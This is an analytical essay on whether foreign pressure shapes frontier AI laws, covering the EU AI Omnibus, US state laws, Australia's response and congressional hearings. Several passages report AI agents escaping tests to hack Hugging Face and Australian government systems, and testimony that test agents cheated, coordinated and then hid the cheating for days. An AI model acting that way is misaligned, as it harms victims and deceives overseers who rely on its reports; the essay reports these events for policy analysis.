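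The simplification drive that Draghi's report encouraged went well beyond technology. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026) notes that the AI Omnibus was part of the seventh of ten simplification packages the Commission had proposed since February 2025. Others dealt with farm subsidies, defence and chemicals. Given this wider programme, the Commission would very likely have looked at the AI Act even if Trump had lost the 2024 election.

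American companies lobbied hard for looser rules. Verdict (2025) cites an estimate by two campaign groups that the technology industry spent more than €151 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025. The companies had direct access to European officials and didn't need the White House to speak for them. But they were disappointed with the outcome. CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* (2026), a statement by the American industry group's European office, called the postponement "the bare minimum", given how late the standards were. CCIA Europe had wanted twelve extra months to meet a new duty to label AI-generated content, but the law gives four, and only to systems already on the market. It also complained that Parliament and the Council had rejected a Commission proposal to stop requiring companies to register certain systems in an EU database. Legislators desperate to satisfy American companies would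 probably have accepted that proposal.

The US government's threats were probably not the main reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. Washington said much less about those duties than about the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. These were the laws it attacked most often, yet the EU kept enforcing both. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million under the Digital Markets Act, and in December it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act.

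The timing of the tariff threat also fits poorly with this explanation. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that Trump lacked the authority for many of the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency powers law, as Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026) describes. The administration started to replace them through Section 301, but for a while its power to hurt European exporters was in doubt. In March, Parliament and the Council both adopted positions that kept the delay and removed the condition attached to it. This is only modest evidence against the explanation, because both institutions expected new tariffs and had their own deadline in August.

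American pressure may still have played a smaller part. According to Putnam, a threat works best when people in the target country already want what the foreign government wants, as they did here. Worries about tariffs may have helped supporters of a delay win the argument inside the Commission, or encouraged the Commission to act in 2025 instead of waiting to see whether the standards would arrive. But the late standards and the demands from European companies and governments are enough to explain the postponement.

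### What the United States has demanded since

On 24 July 2026, the day the AI Omnibus was published, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU. He accused it of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). He objected to fines on American technology companies, mainly in competition cases, and AP reported that tariffs on European imports could follow. Three days earlier, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) had described a letter from members of Congress asking for such an investigation into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act.

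Trump's announcement is separate from two other Section 301 cases, neither of which was about AI law. Washington opened one in March into excess manufacturing capacity in sixteen economies, including the EU. The other concerned goods made with forced labour and led to tariffs on 60 trading partners on the same day as Trump's announcement. Stratfor's *New U.S. Section 301 Tariffs Keep EU Duties Within Agreed Ceiling* (2026) reports that the EU received the lower of two rates, 10%.

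The new investigation could not have caused the AI Omnibus, because the presidents of Parliament and the Council had already signed it on 8 July. If any European officials had hoped the delay would earn goodwill in Washington, the investigation suggests it earned little. Section 301 had been under discussion for months. In June, ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) described how Washington might use it against the Digital Markets Act if talks failed. It quoted the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying in April that the two sides were discussing that law "really for the first time ever".

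In its next demand, on 14 August, the United States urged the EU to ease its laws on large companies' supply chains, arguing that the EU had pledged not to let such measures hamper trade, according to CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026). The EU had already narrowed those laws under pressure from businesses, but Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) reports that Washington thought the changes too small. As with the AI Act, European businesses also wanted the laws loosened. No American demand about the AI Act seems to have become public since August 2026, though diplomats may have raised it in private.

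Meanwhile, the Commission has started to use its powers over frontier developers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the Commission's AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. The victims included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Formal investigations could open in December, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

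The Commission may not win. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to these incidents because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real companies. The counterargument is that neither developer meant its tests to leave a closed environment. A court may have to decide whether the exemption applies.

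### Did the frontier rules survive the pressure?

The record so far suggests that outside pressure helped delay rules that many Europeans already wanted to delay, but left the rules on frontier models in place. The first of three serious objections to this reading is that it understates Washington's role in the delay.

On 4 July 2025, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, rejected calls for a pause, saying, "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period." Four and a half months later, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which would delay the rules for high-risk systems. In the meantime, the EU and the US had reached their trade deal and Trump had threatened tariffs over digital rules. On 7 November, the *Financial Times* quoted a senior EU official as saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the AI Act and other digital laws. This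 is the most direct evidence of American influence on the AI Omnibus, and the official had little obvious reason to invent it.

The official's account is limited evidence of US pressure, because talking to a foreign government about a bill is normal and the official did not say that the Americans had asked for a particular clause. Regnier's denial was also firmer than the Commission's position. Virkkunen had said in June that she would not rule out postponing parts of the AI Act if the standards were late. When Regnier spoke, the rules on general-purpose models were four weeks from taking effect, so the Commission had good reason to sound firm. The duties it later postponed were not the ones the US Mission had attacked.

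The second objection is that the statute alone doesn't show whether the rules weakened. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a research note for the European Parliament, describes the Code as key to the Act's implementation. A softer Code therefore weakens the law, even if every article survives. Enforcement could also weaken the rules without changing the text, if officials avoid cases that might provoke a tariff. I think this is the strongest argument against the claim that the frontier rules withstood US pressure.

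The Code did become looser, but the evidence points mainly to companies as the cause. The planned investigations are, so far, evidence against the view that US pressure has weakened enforcement. They concern the two most prominent American developers, and the Commission has prepared them while Washington is investigating the EU over fines on American technology firms.

The third objection is that the EU's frontier rules may have survived because Washington never tried very hard to remove them. Apart from one letter in the spring of 2025, its public threats were about platforms, taxes and fines. By 2026 the White House had made its own agreements to test frontier models before release, so it had less reason to object to similar European duties. If so, the rules' survival is weak evidence of what would happen under a serious threat.

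That objection seems correct, and it limits what the European case can teach other governments. The EU kept its frontier rules despite general hostility from its largest trading partner, but it has not yet had to choose between keeping a specific AI obligation and avoiding a specific tariff. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could force that choice, because the Section 301 investigation is about fines on American technology companies. If the Commission dropped its cases soon after an explicit American threat, without a legal reason, that would be much better evidence of foreign influence over a frontier AI law than anything in the history of the AI Omnibus.

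## Whether outside pressure reaches lawmakers in the United States

The United States often threatens other governments over their digital laws but seldom faces threats over its own. Most of the leading AI developers are American, and no foreign government can withhold anything important enough to make Congress change an AI bill. Outsiders who want to influence American law therefore have to use gentler methods. They can write rules that American legislators might copy, protest when an American model causes harm in their country, or negotiate.

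### What the state laws share with foreign texts

California, New York and Illinois have the only frontier AI laws in the country, so any borrowing from abroad should be visible there. CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills (including the three that became law), the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine contain the same four duties. A developer must write a safety framework, publish it (often with parts removed), assess its models for dangerous capabilities, and reduce the risks it finds.

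The texts agree much less on details.

| Text | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | None | Consider outside evaluations where appropriate |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Outside evaluation of the model, with two exceptions |
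| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None required, but developers must disclose whether they used any |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly independent audit |

California and New York probably did not copy the EU, since their laws share almost none of its numbers. The computing threshold for the EU's heaviest duties is a tenth of the two states' threshold. Both states also reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Their laws focus on mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, whereas the EU also counts a single death or a violation of fundamental rights as a serious incident.

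The compute threshold in the state laws has an American source. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the number. According to CSIS, the order also served as a benchmark for EU negotiators, who were writing their own rules on frontier models at about the same time and settled on a lower figure. On this point, the United States seems to have influenced the EU.

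American legislators also left out the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, the promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing such models, but the signed version does not. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, consistent with its promise at Seoul, but no authority could have ordered it to do so.

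### Where the shared duties came from

The companies are the most likely common source of the four duties. Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit and before any of these laws, and California's legislature treated such frameworks as existing industry practice. A 2025 Oxford University study cited by CSIS also found a great deal in common between company frameworks and the EU's Code.

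CSIS calls the process "coevolution" and doubts that the American laws are a case of the Brussels Effect. Largely the same people and firms advised legislators on both sides of the Atlantic between late 2023 and 2025, so the foreign and American texts share a cause. For example, Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, vice-chaired the working group on transparency for the EU's Code and co-wrote the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

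This conclusion calls for some caution because the CSIS report tries to persuade a Washington audience that dislikes European regulation. It recommends that the US government not regard the state laws as imports from the EU, and the opposite finding would have undermined that recommendation. But anyone can check the report's case by comparing the laws' thresholds and deadlines.

Politicians' statements at the time also point to domestic sources. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she said it built on California's framework. Senator Wiener wrote SB 53 as a rewrite of his own failed bill. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI wrote to Newsom and suggested that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets state officials accept equivalent federal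 rules on incident reporting but has no such provision for European rules, so California's politicians did not tie their law to a European text even when a large local company asked them to.

SB 53 refers to foreign work in one place, where it requires large developers to explain how they take account of international standards in their safety frameworks. Each company decides which standards matter, so foreign standards bodies can influence the frameworks without any change to the statute.

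Two provisions seem more likely to have come from abroad. One covers the risk that people lose control of a model, which SB 53 was the first of the state bills to include. The Bletchley Declaration and the EU's AI Act had already mentioned problems of control, and Newsom's experts had drawn on the International AI Safety Report. But the 2023 frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI also covered models that could act or copy themselves without human help, so legislators could have taken the idea from either the international documents or the companies.

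The other case is the outside audit in Illinois. California's SB 1047 would have required yearly audits in 2024, before the EU published its final Code with a duty of outside evaluation in July 2025. California legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 that same month and later removed it, but given the earlier bill, the timing is weak evidence of European influence. The idea had failed twice in California and once in New York before Illinois enacted it. The Illinois audit also checks whether the company is complying, while the EU's Code has outsiders test the model itself.

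After SB 53 passed, American legislators had a politically safe text to copy. CSIS suggests that it produced a "lock-in effect", with New York and a pending Massachusetts bill quickly moving towards it. The Great American AI Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released as a draft in June 2026, has the same core duties as SB 53. It adds a scheme from Virginia and Connecticut in which independent organisations verify what developers do, and it would override state laws on AI development for three years. Foreign experts have contributed ideas, but no duty in the three state laws would clearly have been missing without them.

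### Foreign governments after the agent break-ins

Even if foreign examples have had little effect on US lawmakers, harm to other countries might have more. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in mid-September. At least three other government systems in the country were affected.

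Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public while he was in New York for the UN General Assembly. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he described it in his UN speech and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. The visit was a good opportunity to ask for a change in American law, but his known demands were for OpenAI to behave differently and for Australia to legislate.

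Australia has since moved quickly on its own law. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and announced an AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the regulator will use financial penalties to enforce standards on every frontier developer that wants to operate in Australia. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), drawing on the *Guardian*'s coverage, lists six duties under consideration, including publishing safety frameworks, notifying the government of incidents rapidly and allowing independent evaluation. All of these closely resemble provisions in the EU's Code or the American state laws, so in this case foreign legislators seem to be learning from texts that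 Americans helped to write.

The review also asked officials to consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Such an offence would go further than any American frontier AI law.

It makes sense for Australia to put pressure on the companies instead of Congress. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both have partners waiting for approval to build very large data centres in Australia, one in Sydney (612 megawatts) and one in Queensland (2.16 gigawatts). Australian officials can refuse those permits, but they have no comparable leverage over Congress. The Trump administration also already resents Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and its plan to make platforms pay for news. Johanna Weaver, a former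 Australian cyber negotiator at the UN, said the country was in a position to lead an international campaign for better AI safeguards. By early December, that campaign had not produced a public demand for a specific American law.

A small and fairly obvious amendment would require American developers to notify foreign victims. California's SB 53 covers incidents such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that takes health statistics from a public website would probably fall outside that definition, unless the deception clause applied. Even if it did, OpenAI would have reported the incident to California's emergency services office, and the state's law would not have required it to tell Australia. If Congress passed a notification duty after Australia had asked for it, Australia's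 influence would be easy to trace.

### What Congress heard about

Congress was already interested before Albanese spoke. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is based in New York. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into the breach on 10 September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". By the next day senators from both parties were demanding information from the company, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026). Albanese's disclosure came almost two weeks later, so it can't have caused the inquiry or the demands.

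It could still have contributed to what followed. On 29 September, about a week after the disclosure, Hawley announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and make clear that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to them. He held a hearing on "rogue AI" the next day. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators and witnesses kept returning to the Hugging Face case. Chris Painter, president of the American evaluation group METR, testified that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents for a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it.

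Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, did tell senators at the hearing about a foreign victim, the water company in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system steered a hacker towards the plant's control network and quickly tried thousands of passwords there. None worked, because the company had replaced the default ones. Gaudette worried that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to defend themselves. He didn't need a request from Mexico's government to use the case as a warning of what could happen in the United States.

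The hearing also shows how foreign expertise can reach Congress without foreign pressure. One of the five witnesses, Marius Hobbhahn, runs Apollo Research, an evaluation group that began in London. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he recommended mandatory evaluations while companies are still developing a model and using it internally. If a federal law eventually includes that requirement, Apollo may deserve some of the credit, but the Senate invited the advice and Apollo was not speaking for a foreign government.

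The House Oversight Committee held its own hearing, *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), on 2 December. Hugging Face was again a leading example, according to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026).

No American bill or order appears to have cited the Australian breach as a reason to act, and the breach does not seem to have played a large part in either hearing, though someone may have mentioned it in passing or in written testimony. Its small role is still informative, because a breach of a close ally's health system would be a useful example for anyone who wants stricter rules. Hawley and the Democrats didn't need it because they had an American victim and a more dramatic attack. Foreign harm might matter more if the next serious incident has no American victim.

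### What moved the White House in 2026

The federal government's own shift began with Anthropic's Mythos model. In April 2026 the company limited access to a small group of vetted organisations because the model was so good at finding software weaknesses. CSIS says Mythos reportedly found thousands in major operating systems without human help. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then said the White House was considering an order under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe".

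Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, was weaker than this. It invites developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release, so officials can check them for security risks. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the order expressly does not create a licensing or compulsory approval requirement.

Companies soon had reason to doubt how voluntary this was. Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards for public use, and reports followed that users could get round them. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from both models and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at the time, so it disabled the models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. HSF Kramer says this was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier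 models. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with approved organisations.

Foreign governments do not seem to have caused any of this. None had publicly asked for the order. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that the administration had told the UN in September 2025 that countries should keep control of their own AI policies. The measures also hurt foreign users by cutting off their access, which would be an unlikely response to foreign concerns. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over its loss of access. The alarm over Mythos, by contrast, explains both the timing and the emphasis on cybersecurity.

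Foreign influence is easier to find in earlier events. The federal centre that tests the models began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in London in November 2023, the same week as the Bletchley summit. Britain was setting up its own institute, and in 2024 the two institutes tested an Anthropic model together before its release. When the White House wanted early access to models in 2026, it already had an agency with experience testing them. Britain's example may have influenced the decision to create that agency, although Biden's executive order had given the Commerce Department related tasks a few days before the announcement.

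Companies added domestic pressure for clearer rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for more regulation of powerful models. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier developers told Politico in late June that improvised controls were doing more damage than anything Biden had proposed. Many in the industry had supported Trump because he promised to leave AI alone. On 29 September, executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House, which Trump called "morally binding". Neither those commitments nor the June order is a frontier AI law, because developers face no legal penalty for ignoring them.

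By mid-October, the administration had still not published the framework that followed the June order. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, treats it as effectively a licensing system and says it was unclear whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain because a decision in Washington could end its AI Security Institute's early access to American models, even if Parliament passes no AI law.

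### Talks with China

China is the only foreign country whose actions could remove a major obstacle to American regulation. The two countries held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement placed no duty on any AI developer.

By September 2026, fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). No public agreement since then appears to commit either government to changing its laws on frontier models.

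An agreement could still affect Congress, where opponents of new rules often argue that the United States could lose to China. At Hawley's hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Rick Scott of Florida made a similar case. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Under Putnam's account of bargaining at two levels, a Chinese promise to restrain its own developers would help American supporters of regulation, who could cite it in answer to Ernst.

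Lawmakers would have to believe the promise. A government can count a rival's missiles more easily than it can see what the rival's developers are training, so sceptics in Congress would ask how anyone could check that the promise was being kept. Some opponents of regulation have other objections, such as cost or distrust of government, that would remain after a deal.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, challenged the argument without waiting for a deal. He found it hard to believe that China, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its own economy. He has a point, but China's strict rules on what chatbots may tell people don't show that it would slow the development of its most capable models.

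The talks are also limited as a source of pressure. China has not publicly demanded a change in American law in return for anything. If the United States did adopt limits as part of a deal, it would be conceding them in a negotiation that both leaders wanted, and domestic fear of AI would be one of Trump's reasons for negotiating.

### Foreign rules as a warning

American opponents of regulation also use Europe as an example. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* argues that allied governments are weakening American companies while Chinese companies face no comparable burden at home. It lists the EU, Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Britain as having proposed or enacted rules aimed at the same American firms.

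Its evidence is mostly about subjects other than testing AI models. For example, Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act. ITIF calculates that this equals 355 engineers working full-time for a year. Meta has more than 60,000 employees, so that is well under 1% of its workforce.

ITIF also says American companies have paid 83% of all fines under the GDPR, although they supply only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications services. This comparison doesn't show discrimination. American technology firms serve many of their European customers through subsidiaries in places such as Ireland, and those sales don't count as imports in trade statistics. The maximum fine also depends on a firm's worldwide revenue, so larger companies can be fined more.

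The figures on China have a similar problem. A RAND study that ITIF cites found that the global market share of Chinese language models rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The largest gains were in developing countries, where the EU's rules do not apply. R1 was cheap to use and free to download, which explains the gains better than EU regulation does.

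A fairer version of the argument is that any compliance work takes skilled people away from other work, which affects a small developer more than Meta. That is a good reason to limit frontier duties to the largest companies, as California and New York have done, but not much of a reason to have no duties at all.

The influence of such comparisons on votes is uncertain. In 2025 Republican leaders proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters said would keep American firms ahead of China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The governors of California, New York and Illinois signed frontier AI laws within about a year of that vote. The argument about rivalry with China has been more effective at keeping Congress from passing its own rules, since opponents can do that just by preventing agreement.

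### What the next Congress is likely to draw on

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their plans so far draw on American sources. At the December hearing, Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, argued that companies which build models capable of such breaches must also be responsible for securing them. The SAFE AI Act, outlined by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to disclose how much of their research AI is doing. Three states already require the safety frameworks. The disclosure requirement responds to a worry witnesses raised at Hawley's hearing about AI systems taking over the work of building their successors.

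Republicans who resist new rules also argued largely on domestic grounds. Eric Burlison of Missouri wanted to know where existing laws on hacking, fraud and theft fall short before he considers new ones. He also warned that a regulation that takes two or three years to write may be out of date when it comes into force. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American non-profit, said the breaches came from human decisions, such as how to build the test environment, and that the law could already hold companies to a standard of reasonable care.

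The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone specifically intended to enter a computer without permission, according to CyberScoop. In many of the reported cases, no person had told the AI agent to break in. Congress could close this gap without mentioning a foreign country. Doing so would help American victims, and also foreign ones if American prosecutors chose to act for them.

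No leader of the incoming majority appears to have proposed copying a foreign frontier AI law. When members of both parties look abroad, they mostly focus on China, and many want tougher export controls on AI chips.

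## When foreign criticism strengthens the other side

Foreign pressure on a government can strengthen support for the policy it was meant to change, an effect political scientists call backlash. American opponents of AI regulation already use European rules as a bad example, but backlash goes further, because it can turn people with no strong view into defenders of the criticised policy. If backlash is common, campaigners for stricter frontier AI laws should be careful about whom they recruit abroad. Governments that threaten other countries over their AI laws may also be helping to keep those laws in place.

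### Why criticism might backfire

The theory holds that people draw part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, so a citizen who hears foreigners condemn her country may feel insulted herself. She can protect her self-respect by deciding that the critics are hostile or ignorant and supporting the criticised policy more firmly than before. A leader then gains votes by defying the critics and looks weak by giving way. People at home who already wanted the change end up on the same side of the argument as the foreign critics.

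Snyder (2019) explains in *Backlash against human rights shaming* how this reaction can outlast the news story that set it off. When foreigners seem to condemn a whole culture, religious leaders and other established elites can present resistance as a defence of tradition and recruit ordinary people to it. If the resistance grows into a mass movement with its own institutions, reformers may end up further from their goal than before.

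Critics find it hard to condemn a government without seeming to condemn its people. In March 2019, Snyder read the ten latest reports from the campaign group Human Rights Watch. By his count, six to eight criticised a government harshly enough to humiliate it, and all ten described abuses that reflected widespread public attitudes. He thinks criticism is least likely to backfire when it comes from inside the group and concerns a specific behaviour that people can change. Most criticism of a frontier AI law would be specific, and few people's identity depends on a computing threshold. But critics could still offend national pride if they attacked a country's ambition to lead the world in AI.

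Rochelle Terman, a political scientist, puts more weight on the relationship between the two governments. In an interview with the University of Chicago about her 2023 book, *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, she says that a government that criticises a friend puts trade or security cooperation at risk. It therefore tends to speak up only when it cares about the issue, and the friend takes it seriously. A rival risks little and may simply enjoy the embarrassment it causes, so people in the target country can easily dismiss its criticism. Terman concludes that governments criticise most often where criticism is least likely to help. In an earlier interview, *State shaming often ineffective*, published by the Stanford research centre CISAC, she said that criticism works best when the target is a strong ally that already shares the standard in question.

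Terman and Erik Voeten tested the claim about friends using more than 40,000 recommendations from the UN's Universal Periodic Review. In this process, governments examine one another's human rights records, and the country under review must say publicly which recommendations it accepts. Governments were gentler with countries to which they had ties such as a military alliance, arms sales or aid, but those countries accepted their recommendations more often than nearly identical ones from other states.

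This is good evidence that governments listen more to their friends, but weaker evidence about whether they change their laws, because accepting a recommendation is only a promise. Countries under review also tend to invite friendly governments to speak, expecting to return the favour, although comparing like with like should remove much of that problem.

### Americans and the Paris Agreement

Survey experiments can show whether citizens react as the theory predicts. Tingley and Tomz ran four, using the scenario already described, in which the United States has promised to cut its carbon emissions by 25%. In the first, 2,884 Americans each read that the government passed no new laws, passed laws that cut emissions by 5%, or kept its promise in full. Half also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

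| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% | −1 point |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% | −22 points |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% | −3 points |

Foreign criticism changed opinions only when people could disagree about the government's record. Hardly anyone approved of doing nothing, so critics had few people left to persuade. When the government had kept its promise, most people seem to have found the criticism unreasonable. A 5% cut left room for disagreement because the government had acted but still broken its promise.

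These figures also show that foreign criticism can strengthen a government's incentive to keep its promises. Without criticism, making the full 25% cut instead of a 5% cut raises approval by only 9 points, from 64% to 73%. If foreigners criticise broken promises but not kept ones, it raises approval by about 30 points, from 42% to 73%.

The government can weaken this incentive with words alone. In the second experiment, 1,160 people read that it had apologised and said it would work to cut emissions in future. If the government had cut emissions by 5%, criticism then lowered its approval by only 8 points instead of 22. Its approval would be 56%, so keeping the promise would raise it by about 17 points, not 30. Tingley and Tomz don't know how long the public would go on accepting apologies from a government that did nothing more. In the third experiment, 1,214 people read that the government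 had told other countries to stop meddling. Criticism still lowered its approval by 16 points, and this reply backfired among Democrats.

Criticism of the half-kept promise reduced approval of the 5% cut by 24 points among Democrats and by 15 among Republicans. It had the effect critics would have wanted even in the party more sceptical of climate policy.

The fourth experiment, with 2,878 people in January 2021, varied who criticised. Approval fell by 13 to 19 points whether the critics were American allies, other countries or both, and the differences between these groups were too small to be meaningful.

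These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to influence a government through its voters, but they concern a promise the country had made publicly. No government has made a comparable promise to other countries to pass a frontier AI law. A critic would therefore have to argue that the law was needed, which is harder than pointing out a broken promise.

### Israel, Brazil and China

Efrat and Yair (2022), in *International rankings and public opinion*, found something close to the opposite in Israel. Every year the US State Department ranks countries by their efforts against human trafficking. Israel was in the top group, Tier 1, from 2012 until the department moved it to Tier 2 in 2021. That autumn, Efrat and Yair surveyed 1,135 Israelis. Some read about the real demotion and others about an invented one to Tier 3, the lowest group. A comparison group read only that the State Department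 had criticised Israel's efforts. All then said whether Israel should invest more in fighting trafficking, even at the expense of fighting other crimes.

In the comparison group 46% agreed, compared with 45% of people who read about Tier 2 and 37% of those who read about Tier 3. The 9-point drop for Tier 3 narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the result was clearer in a second analysis that allowed for respondents' religion, politics and other characteristics. The backlash disappeared among people who read that India, Nigeria and Kazakhstan were in Tier 3 too, 45% of whom wanted more effort, perhaps because they felt less singled out.

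The comparison group had also read American criticism, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a humiliating grade, not the effect of criticism by itself. Still, Efrat and Yair had expected the opposite result, since most Israelis like the United States and a grade is milder than a denunciation. They also cite an experiment in which Americans became less willing to end prolonged solitary confinement after learning that campaign groups had criticised it, so backlash isn't limited to countries that face constant foreign criticism.

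*Nationalist Backlash Against Foreign Climate Shaming* (Spektor, Mignozzetti and Fasolin, 2022) reports two experiments with nationally representative samples in Brazil. Strong nationalists, meaning people who identified strongly with their country, were more likely than others to reject foreign criticism of Brazil's climate record. The researchers distinguish this from defiance, which means wanting the country to continue or increase the criticised conduct. In their summary for New Security Beat, *Does Foreign Climate Shaming Lead to Nationalist Backlash?*, they report that the vast majority of nationalists rejected the criticism without defying it. For example, a Brazilian could think that President Macron of France has selfish reasons for talking about the Amazon without wanting more deforestation.

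Surveys of this kind make people read criticism they might never have come across otherwise. To address this, Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, asked 1,163 Chinese internet users in June 2021 which of three news stories they would like to read: American condemnation of China's response to COVID-19, foreign students getting vaccinated in Guangzhou, or monster films. He then randomly gave each person either the American criticism or the film story.

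Reading the criticism had no clear effect on the 34% of respondents who had chosen it. Among the other 66%, it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 points on a 100-point scale and with local government by nearly 5. This second group was more nationalist to begin with, as 74% of them scored above average on nationalism, compared with 62% of those who had chosen the criticism.

The same people rallied to their leaders but didn't come to think better of China's COVID policy, which the Americans had criticised. Their support for independent inquiries into how officials had handled the outbreak rose by 5 to 6 points, perhaps because they expected an inquiry to clear their government.

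### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers asked. Tingley and Tomz measured approval of the government's conduct, Efrat and Yair measured support for a policy with a stated cost, and Gruffydd-Jones measured both kinds of attitude and found that only one changed. For someone trying to change a law, a rise in a leader's popularity matters less than a rise in support for the law itself, though a more popular leader can resist pressure more easily.

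The effect of criticism also seems to depend on how it compares with what people already believe. Americans could accept that a 5% cut fell short of a 25% promise. Israelis who had seen their country in the top group for years may have thought a place in the bottom group absurdly harsh, while the actual, milder demotion made no difference to them. If this is right, criticism persuades when it is about as severe as a fair-minded citizen would expect. Nobody has tested this directly, and the Israeli drop is small, so I would want to see it repeated before relying on it.

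Who makes the criticism has mattered less to citizens than Terman's account would suggest. In the American experiment, criticism from allies worked no better than criticism from other countries, and the Israeli backlash was against Israel's closest friend. Governments, however, accept more recommendations from their friends, probably because ministers and diplomats deal with friendly governments every week and could lose something by annoying them, while most voters could not.

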